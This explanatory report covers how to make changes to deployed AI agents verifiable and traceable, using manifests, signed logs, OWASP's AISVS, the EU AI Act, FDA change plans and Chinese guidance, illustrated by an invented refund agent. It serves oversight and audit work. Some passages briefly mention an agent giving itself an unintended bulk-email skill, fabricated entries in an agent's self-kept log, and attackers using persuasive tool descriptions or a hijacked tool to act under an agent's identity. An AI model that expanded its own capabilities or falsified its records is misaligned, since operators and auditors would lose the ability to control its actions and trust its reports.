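# Making changes to deployed AI agents verifiable and traceable: models, knowledge, tools and retirement

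## What a deployed agent consists of and how it changes

A deployed AI agent is a language model that does work for an organisation, such as answering customers or paying out money, using instructions, stored knowledge, memory, software tools and credentials. The operator is the organisation that configures and runs the agent, and the provider is the company that serves the model. Many agents run on a hosted model, which the operator accesses through the provider's interface without holding the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

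Agents keep changing after launch. Operators reword instructions and revise policies, providers replace models, tool owners alter tools, and operators eventually retire the whole agent. A change event is any alteration to a part of the agent that could affect what it does. Anyone explaining an agent's action later needs to know which change events came before it, including those that happened on a provider's or tool owner's systems.

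### The parts of an agent

Government descriptions of an agent largely agree. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and communications regulator, lists the model, its instructions, memory, planning, tools and the protocols that connect them. It then adds logging and controls such as access limits and human approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored by cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also lists outside data sources separately. Neither list of components has a separate entry for the agent's identity. A list used to trace changes needs one, because a new permission can alter what an agent does as much as a new model can.

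A hypothetical refund agent at an online retailer illustrates these parts. It runs on one hosted model, which the operator knows only by name. Its instructions (the system prompt, which the software puts before every conversation) set its tone, its limits and the cases that must go to a person. Its knowledge base is an index of 12,000 passages from return policies, product terms and help articles. Its memory holds short notes that the agent writes about earlier conversations, such as a customer's preferred language. The agent has six tools and nine grants. A grant is a permission for the agent's identity to do something in a particular system.

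| Tool or store (invented) | Who runs it | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Retailer | Read orders |
| Delivery tracking | Courier company | Read deliveries |
| Payment history | Payment company | Read payments |
| Issue refund | Payment company | Create refunds of up to $200 |
| Send email | Retailer | Send from the refunds address |
| Open case | Retailer | Create a case for a member of staff |
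| Passage index (a store) | Retailer | Read passages |
| Memory (a store) | Retailer | Read notes |
| Memory (a store) | Retailer | Write notes |

The model never reads all 12,000 passages. A separate, smaller model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer writes, the software computes an embedding *q* for the message and compares it with the embedding *p* of each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

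cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

Retrieval puts the highest-scoring passages, say the top five, into the model's input, and the rest have no effect on that conversation. An edit to one passage can therefore make no difference to most customers but reverse the answer for a few. Switching to another embedding model can change which passages are retrieved even when the policy text stays the same.

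A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input format. The model uses these to choose a tool, so the description is a working part of the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The refund agent gets its delivery tracking over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which agents discover and call tools, so the courier's staff write that tool's definition and can change it.

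*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. The simplest credential is an API key, a secret string that works for whoever holds it, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief. An access token usually has a narrower scope. In the common OAuth scheme, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes it, an authorization server issues each permission as a grant, and the token carries that grant to the system that must honour it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that even a valid credential can show what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, since its configuration may change between enrolment and action.

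### Same name, different behaviour

At every step, the software combines the instructions, retrieved passages, memory notes, tool definitions and conversation so far into one long input, from which the model produces its next sentence or tool call. A change to any part of this input can change the output while the agent's name, web page and reply format stay the same.

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which affected the interface other developers use to access the same models. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped an efficiency measure that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug also cleared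 it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier choices. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more.

The bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, and the 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of evaluations that Anthropic ran during the investigation. Anthropic took more than a week to identify the bug even though it could inspect every layer of the system, and an operator using another company's model can inspect much less.

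The same agent can answer the same request in different ways, so a different answer does not necessarily mean that the agent has changed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) treats an agent as a triple, *A* = (*M*, Σ, *P*). *M* is the model, Σ is the external state that the operator controls, such as standing rules and memory, and *P* is the interaction protocol, meaning the task and how the software presents it. Under the paper's definition, behaviour has drifted only if the difference between the old and new agents exceeds the variation across repeated runs of one unchanged triple.

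For agents whose requests end in a handful of outcomes, *RADE* (2026) offers a simple quantity:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* reaches on request *x*. Suppose the refund agent's operator edits the prompt, replays 1,000 old requests, and finds that 40 end differently. *D* is then 0.04. If two runs of the old version already disagree on 35 of the same requests, the edit may explain very little. Such noise is realistic: *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites measurements by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which a model version disagreed with itself on repetition at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. *D* also misses any change inside an outcome. A correct refund with a false explanation in the email still counts as a refund.

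### Who starts a change

Ordinary change control developed around code. A developer proposes an edit in a shared repository, a colleague reviews it, automated tests run, and the release gets a version number. This process covers only changes that pass through the repository. Sorting changes by who starts them is useful mainly because it shows how many happen outside the repository and who holds the evidence of them.

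| Who starts it | Example in the invented refund agent | Does ordinary change control see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A manager shortens the return window in the policy text | Yes for code; for prompts and documents, only if they sit in the repository |
| Provider | New weights go live behind the model's name | Only if the operator has to switch to a new name |
| Tool owner | The courier rewrites its tool description | No, unless the operator stores and compares definitions |
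| The agent | It saves a note that a customer "always gets full refunds" | No |

Even changes that operators make themselves can go unrecorded or untested. Discussing the registers that banks keep of their models, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) note in *Recursive Governance* that a prompt edit outside the scope of change control can alter an agent's purpose with no model change on record. *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes*, from Amazon Web Services, warns that release pipelines without tests of agent behaviour let faulty prompts and tools reach users, because unit tests don't catch them.

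When a provider makes a change, the operator does not get to decide whether to adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a team gets a new version of a component, tests it and then chooses whether to adopt it. A model provider can change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged address. Narayanan and Nagaraj observe that an agent that passed validation yesterday may run on materially different weights today without any internal change event. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An outside test like this can establish that behaviour changed, but not what the provider altered.

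*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists many kinds of change that tool owners make, including rewording descriptions, making optional parameters required, and replacing or removing whole tools. Surapani and colleagues note that a changed description or an added tool can expand what an agent can do without any deployment of code. It is less clear how often tools change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries, but only 3.3% of their short descriptions, changed within 30 days. Three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed. These figures cover only the registry's text, and both the definitions that a live server sends to an agent and the tool's answers can change independently of it. In *ProbeID* (2026), repeated replays of the same calls showed a divergence that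 rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 at day 55, while the version pin, the operator's fixed reference to one release, showed no change.

The agent can also change itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) counts an agent as doing so if it writes, revises or selects stored material that steers its later actions, but not if it only retrieves from a fixed collection. Saving notes to memory is a mild form of self-change. Some agents also save skills, which are reusable procedures for later tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a customer service agent that writes itself a "send bulk email" skill and so gains a capability its designers never intended.

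These changes bypass review by default, but they are among the easier ones to record. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) argues that people can directly inspect instructions, memory and code and compare their versions, whereas explaining why two models behave differently can take controlled experiments. *EvoAgent* (2026) describes a system that takes advantage of this. The agent may only propose a change to a skill, and the software keeps one previous version so that the user can undo the change.

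### Verifiable, traceable and auditable

A claim about an agent is verifiable when someone can check it without trusting the person who makes it. Much of this checking relies on two cryptographic tools, digests and digital signatures. A digest is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. According to the *message digest* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest. If the retailer gives an auditor the digest of its refund policy in March, the auditor can compute the digest of the file provided in June and see whether the two match. A digital signature also shows who signed a file, though not whether its contents are true. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify who signed and that the content has not changed.

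An action is traceable when records link it back to the configuration, the approval and the person behind it. NIST's *Security Audit Trail* entry describes tracing in both directions, from transactions forward to records and from records back to transactions.

A complete log that its own author can edit is traceable but not verifiable. An auditor can trace each refund in it to a model, a policy version and an approver, but the team that keeps the log could have rewritten any line. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) places such a log at the bottom of a four-step scale of integrity. Above it are append-only logs, then hash-chained logs, in which digests link the entries so that altering one breaks the links after it, and finally signed logs. Records can also be verifiable but not traceable. The refund agent's prompt, policy text and payment record might all carry valid signatures,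 but if nobody recorded which prompt and policy text were in force when a given refund went out, an auditor can't connect them to that refund.

Auditability requires enough evidence to reach a judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Zhao applies the idea to single claims, treating a claim as auditable once it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

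A log can be verifiable and traceable and still not contain enough information to settle such a claim. Suppose an outside firm keeps the refund agent's log, signs it, and links every refund to a configuration and an approver, but does not store the amounts. No one can then determine from the log whether any refund exceeded $200, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues call such an action covered but not recoverable.

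A signed log may be intact but incomplete. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Accurate entries can also mislead. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool and approves payments under the trusted agent's identity, and the audit log looks legitimate.

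### The questions behind one refund

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer pays $180 for a lamp, receives it broken, gets a $60 refund from the agent and complains five weeks later. The operator has to establish several things.

- **Which model made the decision?** The name in the settings may be the same as on the day, with different weights behind it.
- **Which policy text did the model have in its input?** The passage on damaged goods may since have changed, and even the right wording played no part if retrieval ranked it sixth and the software passed on five.
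- **Which version of the tool answered?** The courier may have begun to report damaged parcels simply as "delivered".
- **On whose authority did the money go out?** A $60 refund lies within the $200 grant. Someone approved that grant, however, and the operator needs to know who, for what purpose, and whether the identity that used it still had an accountable owner.

The same question applies to the memory notes, because a line such as "customer accepts partial refunds" could have changed the decision without anyone having read it. The answers have to come from records made on the day of the decision rather than from inspecting the agent as it runs today, since every part could have changed in the five weeks since. The first record needed is a manifest, which lists every part of the agent at one moment with the version or digest of each.

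## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Governments and standards bodies have mostly issued advice about changing an agent. The binding rules on change mainly cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices, and the European Union's rules for high-risk uses do not apply yet. None of these rules requires the invented retailer to keep a manifest of its refund agent. The retailer's payment company could still require one by writing a voluntary standard into their contract.

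### Advice from five governments

The cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published their joint guidance on agents on 30 April 2026, according to a press release from the NSA (2026), one of the two American co-authors. The agencies recommend practices in it but attach no penalties.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, tie each identity to an authorised role, and periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running. Suppose the retailer's registry holds 30 agents, its systems show 31 running, and 28 appear on both lists. Three agents are running without approval, and two registered agents are not running. Those two may be retired agents whose credentials still work. If they also have no owner or current purpose, they are orphaned identities.

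The agencies also want systems to refuse any agent or cryptographic key that is missing from the registry. The retailer can enforce this on its own systems, but the courier and the payment company do not check its registry, so an old key may keep working at those companies until someone revokes it.

The agencies recommend an approved list of tools that specifies versions as well as names, with regular checks that those versions are still secure. They also advise operators to log every change of identity or privilege and to audit the log for drift. Agents should not be able to alter their own privileges. If one agent delegates a task to another, the delegation should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. A single review of permissions at launch is not enough. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a procurement agent keeps broad access to financial systems because its organisation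 evaluated the permissions only at initial deployment.

The guidance also says that developers should build in versioning and rollback so that operators can return an agent to behaviour known to be good, and that operators should reduce an agent's autonomy and access when evaluations show failures. To protect logs as evidence, it says that agents should have no write access to them and that a person should review any request to delete them.

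The guidance covers an agent's design, development, deployment and operation, but not its retirement, which is the main omission. The agencies advise using short-lived credentials, which expire when a job is complete. This would limit what a retired agent leaves behind, but the agencies do not describe how to retire one. They also make no specific recommendation for cases where a provider changes a hosted model without notice.

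### Requirements that an auditor can test

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its work on web security, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a voluntary catalogue of requirements, each worded so that someone can test it. Vaguer advice, such as "maintain comprehensive logs", leaves an auditor to decide how much logging is enough. OWASP suggests that buyers refer to specific requirements when they assess vendors. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* reports 12 chapters and 191 requirements. The requirements fall into three levels, and OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, which would include the refund agent.

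Chapter 3 covers changes to models. The requirements described here follow its April 2026 draft, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*. Requirement numbers have changed between drafts. For example, 3.1.3 covers signature checks in the April draft, but in *C03 モデルライフサイクル管理と変更管理 (Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control)*, a Japanese translation of an earlier draft, it covers tracking which services depend on a model. OWASP warns that identifiers may change and recommends citing them with the version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. A contract or audit should therefore take both the number and the wording from the locked 1.0 release.

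The April draft requires an immutable audit record whenever someone deploys, reconfigures or retires a model (Level 2). The record identifies the model, the agents that use it, the time, the authenticated person or system that made the change, the type of change, and the state before and after. The earlier state matters for the disputed $60 refund because an auditor who reads only "model setting updated, 3 June" can't tell what was running on 2 June.

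Four requirements concern hosted models:

| Draft requirement, April 2026 | Level |
|---|---|
| List each hosted model with its provider, address, identifier, version if available, and any fallback model | 1 |
| Log the exact identifier that the provider returns, or record that it returned none | 2 |
| Repeat the security evaluation after a provider's change before continued use in high-risk workflows | 2 |
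| Stop, or obtain explicit approval, if the provider gives too little information to verify the model | 3 |

These leave a gap at Level 2. The refund agent may keep issuing refunds using a model that nobody can identify, as long as its log records that the identifier is missing. The duty to re-evaluate also depends on learning that the provider has changed something. A stricter control, still under development at FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, requires every production call to a model to specify an explicit version. A fixed version name makes a planned upgrade visible, but detecting an unannounced one requires testing the model's behaviour.

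An operator without access to the model's weights cannot meet some of the draft's requirements. Level 1 requires cryptographic signatures on all model files, and Level 2 requires a rollback that restores weights, configuration and dependencies together. The retailer can restore its own prompt and settings, but it can return to last month's model only if the provider still serves it.

At Level 1, the draft also requires version control and approved review for prompt templates, agent policies and tool definitions. This would cover the manager's unrecorded prompt edit. The requirement does not list knowledge-base documents, so it would not clearly cover an edit shortening the return window in one of the 12,000 passages. OWASP has a separate chapter on memory, embeddings and vector databases.

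At Level 3, an emergency shutdown must disable the agent's tools, retrieval connections, database and API credentials, and links to memory as well as its model. If only the refund agent's model were disabled, anyone who had copied its payment key could still use it. A successful shutdown does not complete the agent's retirement, because cutting the link to memory does not erase the notes stored there.

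### When EU law requires a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), some changes have legal consequences. The Act's main duties fall on the "provider" of an AI system, meaning whoever develops it or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A retailer that builds an agent on a hosted model would be the provider of that agent, while the company serving the model would be the provider of a general-purpose model.

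Before a high-risk system enters service, its provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. A "substantial modification" calls for a new one. Article 3(23) sets the test, which reduces to

*S* = not *F* and (*C* or *P*)

where *F* means that the initial assessment foresaw or planned the change, *C* that the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, and *P* that it alters the intended purpose. Take a hypothetical hiring agent assessed for sorting job applications. If its operator starts using it to choose whom to promote, the purpose has changed and a new assessment is due. Correcting a spelling mistake in its emails would normally affect neither compliance nor purpose. A new model lies between these cases, and the answer depends on whether the assessment planned for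 it and what it does to accuracy and the other requirements.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after launch are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A company that buys a high-risk agent and substantially modifies it becomes its provider under the Act, with a provider's duties.

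High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a rejected job applicant complains in the eighth month after the decision, the log of that decision might therefore have been deleted, even though the hiring agent's documentation is still available. The Act's article on logging does not require append-only storage or any other specific protection against tampering.

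These duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market by then will generally come under the duties only after a significant change in design, so an upgrade could bring an old agent under them.

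Retail refunds are not on the Act's high-risk list. Companies offering general-purpose models must already keep their documentation current and make it available to those who build on the model, which would indirectly benefit the retailer. The Act does not expressly require these companies to announce each change before making it.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

American medical device law has a more developed version of the EU's exception. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one. The statute is legally binding, but the FDA's guidance on what a good plan contains, finalised in December 2024, is a set of recommendations.

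According to that guidance, a plan describes the specific modifications, the protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the procedure for releasing the update. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that finds signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still detects at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The manufacturer could then release a version that detects 96% of them, but not one that detects 93%. A version that also diagnoses tumours would fall outside the plan, however well it performs.

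In both systems, the regulator or assessor judges the range of permitted changes rather than each change, but the FDA asks for more of the method in advance. Its guidance also asks manufacturers to consider the combined effect of all planned modifications. If each update may lose one percentage point against its predecessor, five updates can lower detection from 95% to 90% even though each one passes. A fixed minimum detection rate prevents this.

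An operator outside medicine can use the same method for its own approvals. The refund agent's plan might permit a newer model from the same provider if it passes tests on a fixed set of old requests and never exceeds the $200 limit, but require a person to approve any new permission. Such a plan works only for changes the operator knows about, because the operator cannot describe a provider's unannounced changes in advance and would not know when to run the tests.

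### China's policy and the 15 July date

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese authorities led by the Cyberspace Administration issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains no effective date or penalties, and ends with an instruction for the authorities to refine supporting policies. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the Opinions guidelines and gives no enforcement date. Some secondary accounts say the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026, but the official text does not support this. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official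 presents the Opinions as a measure for carrying out the government's wider "AI+" programme.

A different instrument, the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services, took effect that day, 15 July, according to *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026). The Measures apply to public services that imitate human personality to provide continuous emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The three authorities behind the Opinions were among the five that issued the Measures, which may explain the confusion. The Measures would not normally cover a refund agent that only answers questions about parcels.

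The Opinions set a direction for later rules by calling for security standards covering development, deployment, application and maintenance, and for closer management of model access and extension tools. They also encourage work on verifiable and traceable records of agent behaviour in important settings, with blockchain as one possible method. For sensitive sectors, they allow regulators to demand filings, tests and recalls, but only under existing law and security standards. Any enforceable duty on an operator in finance or healthcare therefore comes from the rules of its own sector. For everyday office and entertainment uses, the Opinions rely more on self-assessment and industry self-regulation.

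China's standards bodies have covered retirement in more detail. On 1 July 2026, after a consultation that opened in March, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted guidelines on deploying and using agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) lists a security assessment before use, strict permission controls throughout the agent's life and secure erasure of all data at decommissioning. TC260's practice guidelines are recommendations, although MLex writes that these guidelines "require" the steps. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes this one as support for organisations in line with existing law.

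That law can be binding even where the guideline is not. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires an organisation to delete personal information once the information has served its purpose or the organisation has stopped providing the service, subject to exceptions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Either law could apply to the refund agent's memory notes, although neither contains a procedure for retiring an agent.

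### Standards still in preparation

On 29 July 2026, TC260 also published a draft on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. It covers authentication, access control, agent registration and tool calls, with comments due by 12 August, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). The draft recommends safeguards and is not law, but a binding text may follow. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that authorities have approved a project to write a mandatory national standard. Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* describes eight published national technical guidance documents, designated GB/Z, on connecting agents, including their identity codes, identity management and tool calls.

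In the United States, NIST began work on agent standards in early 2026 with a request for information about agent security and a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Both documents invite comments and impose no duties on operators.

The five-country guidance recommends attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. The proof describes one moment, so a later change can make it out of date. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets research priorities and is not binding, adds re-attestation, a fresh proof of the agent's identity or state after the original has gone out of date. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the operator's own attestation does not cover the model's weights unless the provider supplies a proof of its own.

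### Whether approval delays security fixes

None of these instruments requires fresh approval for every change. Such a rule could leave a security hole discovered on a Friday evening open to attackers until the approvers met on Monday. The EU requires a new assessment only for substantial modifications of high-risk systems. OWASP's April draft lets designated people override a failed validation if they document the business reason.

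Under US law, manufacturers of internet-connected medical devices must plan to issue patches for critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible, outside the regular update cycle. According to FDA guidance on software changes, a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, is unlikely to need a new premarket submission.

The condition "no other effect" is the difficult part. The bug in Anthropic's efficiency measure of March 2026 shows how a narrow change can have wide effects even after code review and automated tests, though that bug did not come from a security fix. An urgent patch gets less testing than an ordinary release.

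The choice is harder with hosted models, because when a provider replaces a vulnerable model, the old version may be unavailable while the operator tests the new one. OWASP's requirement to re-evaluate before continued use would then stop a high-risk workflow until the tests are finished. An operator can shorten the interruption by preparing the tests beforehand and having staff take over the work, but some delay remains.

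Operators can avoid much of the conflict by containing a problem first and repairing it afterwards. The five-country guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the courier's tracking tool starts to leak customers' addresses, the retailer can suspend the tool within minutes, since removing access gives the agent no new power, and have staff look up deliveries by hand. It can then test the repaired version before restoring access. For the refund agent, a day of slower answers is easier to undo than a leak, but a hospital could not treat the loss of a monitoring tool so lightly.

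### Duties by type of change

The table shows who must do what when an agent changes. It gives the postponed dates for EU duties on high-risk AI systems. Sector rules, such as those for banks, may add further duties. The last column lists matters where none of these instruments imposes a binding duty for an ordinary business agent.

| Change | Law | Voluntary | No binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
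| Operator replaces the model | EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028: new assessment if the modification is substantial. US medical devices: follow the authorised plan, or apply again where the change requires it | OWASP: test before release and record the states before and after. Five-country guidance: keep a rollback | Outside approval of the new model |
| Provider changes a hosted model | EU: the model's provider keeps its documentation current | OWASP: log the identifier and re-evaluate high-risk workflows. FINOS: specify a version | Advance notice of every change |
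| Operator edits instructions or knowledge | EU high-risk systems, from the same dates: the same test of substantial modification | OWASP: version control and approved review for prompts | A record of each edit |
| Tool owner alters a tool | No rule specific to agents | Five-country guidance: allow only approved versions | Notice from the tool owner to the operator |
| Operator changes identities or grants | General data protection and security law | Five-country guidance: log and audit changes. OWASP: rotate credentials on a schedule | A registry of agents |
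| Operator retires the agent | EU and China: delete personal data no longer needed, with exceptions | TC260: erase all data securely. OWASP: record the model's retirement | A deadline for revoking every credential |

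## Recording what is running and protecting the record

A manifest of the hypothetical refund agent has to be exact enough for an auditor to tell, months later, whether two refunds came from the same configuration. Names and version numbers are not enough, because anyone with access can edit a file without changing its name. Digests solve this problem for every part that the operator holds as a file, but not for the hosted model, which is the main exception.

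### Building a manifest

A digest depends on the exact bytes of a file, so the operator first has to decide how to write each part. In JSON, a common text format, two files with the same fields in a different order can mean the same thing but have different digests. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore records agent actions in a deterministic form of CBOR, a binary format. This form fixes the order of fields and the encoding of numbers.

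The operator then applies a hash function *H*, such as SHA-256, to each part *p*ᵢ, and applies it again to the list of names and results:

*d*ᵢ = *H*(*p*ᵢ)

*C* = *H*(name₁, *d*₁, name₂, *d*₂, …, nameₙ, *d*ₙ)

SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest, whatever the size of the input. *C* is the digest of the whole configuration. The person responsible for the release signs *C* with a private key that the agent cannot use.

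The refund agent's memory changes with almost every conversation, so including its notes in the manifest would produce a new *C* many times an hour. It is more practical to include the memory's settings in the manifest and the notes in the model's input in the record of each action.

Suppose the courier rewrites the description of its delivery tracking tool from "Returns the status of a parcel" to "Returns the status of a parcel, including damage reports". The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters.

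| Part of the invented refund agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model (a description of it) | 90be | 90be |
| Instructions | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| Agent software, retrieval and memory settings | c27d | c27d |
| Passage index | 18e6 | 18e6 |
| Delivery tracking definition | 71c4 | **e02b** |
| Other five tool definitions | five digests | the same five |
| List of nine grants | a6f3 | a6f3 |
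| Configuration digest *C* | 5d27 | **b8e1** |

Only the edited definition and *C* change. The old signature does not match the new *C*, so someone has to sign again. An auditor who compares the two manifests can find the altered tool immediately but can't tell whether the courier changed a comma or the whole description. Nobody can recover a text from its digest, so the operator must also keep every old version of every part.

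The manifest covers the definition the courier sent, not the courier's software, so if the courier changed how the tool classifies broken parcels but kept the description, every row of the table would stay the same.

A manifest compiled from the repository also lists only what the operator meant to run. Software outside the agent has to compute the digests from the files as they load to list what is actually running. OWASP's April draft, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, applies this principle to model files at Level 1. It calls for checking each file at deployment and again on loading, and for rejecting any file that does not match.

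### The record of each action

Every action record should carry *C*, which takes up 32 bytes and lets an auditor find the right manifest. The rest of the record describes the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a format with eight fields, shown here for the disputed $60 refund.

| Field | Content for the invented refund |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
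| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks on the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version |
| Human approval | The approver, what the approver saw and when, or a note that nobody approved it |
| Execution | The exact call that the software sent to the payment company |
| Effects | The payment company's response |
| Context provenance | Digests of the five retrieved passages, the memory notes and earlier tool results |
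| Code provenance | Digests of the agent software and tools, to which the operator can add *C* |
| Delegation provenance | The other agent that requested the action, if there was one |

The record needs context provenance because *C* identifies all 12,000 passages but doesn't show which five the model read. Recording intent and execution separately lets an auditor see whether the software altered the model's proposal before sending it to the payment company.

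Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between providers and versions, it can contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. An auditor can therefore establish what the model read and did, but has to infer why.

Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. When the same team looked for particular policy checks in simulated incidents, every result of a structured query was relevant, compared with roughly one in 77 results of a text search over unstructured logs (a precision of 0.013).

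### Where a component came from

A digest can show that a file has not changed since the operator recorded the digest, but the file may have been wrong from the start. Suppliers can provide documents about a component's contents, its publisher and how they built it.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of contents. According to a GitHub proposal by the developer ralphbean, a model's bill of materials covers its training datasets, underlying foundation model and software dependencies. The April draft of OWASP's standard requires a bill of materials at Level 1 and gives SPDX and CycloneDX as example formats. The inventory is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a shared component, since the operator can search for that component across all its agents. However, the inventory is the supplier's own claim, and a supplier can omit a component by mistake or on purpose.

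Model signing ties a set of files to whoever signed them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that works much like the refund agent's manifest. The format lists every file in a model, such as the weights and configuration, with a digest for each, and one signature covers the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model.

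A verifier has to know whose signature to expect. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of a tool for signing models, gives a verification command that takes the claimed identity and its identity provider as inputs. The OpenSSF format also allows self-signed certificates and bare keys. With those, a valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the files, so the verifier needs another way to identify the signer.

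The refund agent's operator could use model signing for the small model that computes embeddings, if it runs that model on its own servers. A valid signature would show that the files are the ones the publisher released, but not that the model retrieves the right passages.

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a supplier turned source code into a finished package. Suppliers often use the in-toto format, which identifies the package by its digest and attaches a claim to it. The levels in SLSA's *Build* track grade how hard such a claim is to forge:

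- **Level 1:** The build platform generates a description of who built the package, by what process and from what source. Anyone can easily forge it.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build platform signs the description, which exposes tampering after the build.
- **Level 3:** The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps. Forgery then requires a vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit.

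For the refund agent, this applies to the program that assembles the model's input. The faulty efficiency measure that Anthropic shipped in March 2026 could have had a valid Level 3 attestation, because the attestation covers where the code came from and the bug was in the code itself.

ralphbean notes that all these documents fit into the in-toto format. One question in the proposal is whether a model's signature should also cover the digests of the other documents. If it does not, someone could remove the bill of materials without invalidating the model's signature.

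### What to record for a hosted model

The retailer does not have the hosted model's weights, so the manifest's entry for that model (90be in the table) is a digest of a description and cannot show whether the weights have changed.

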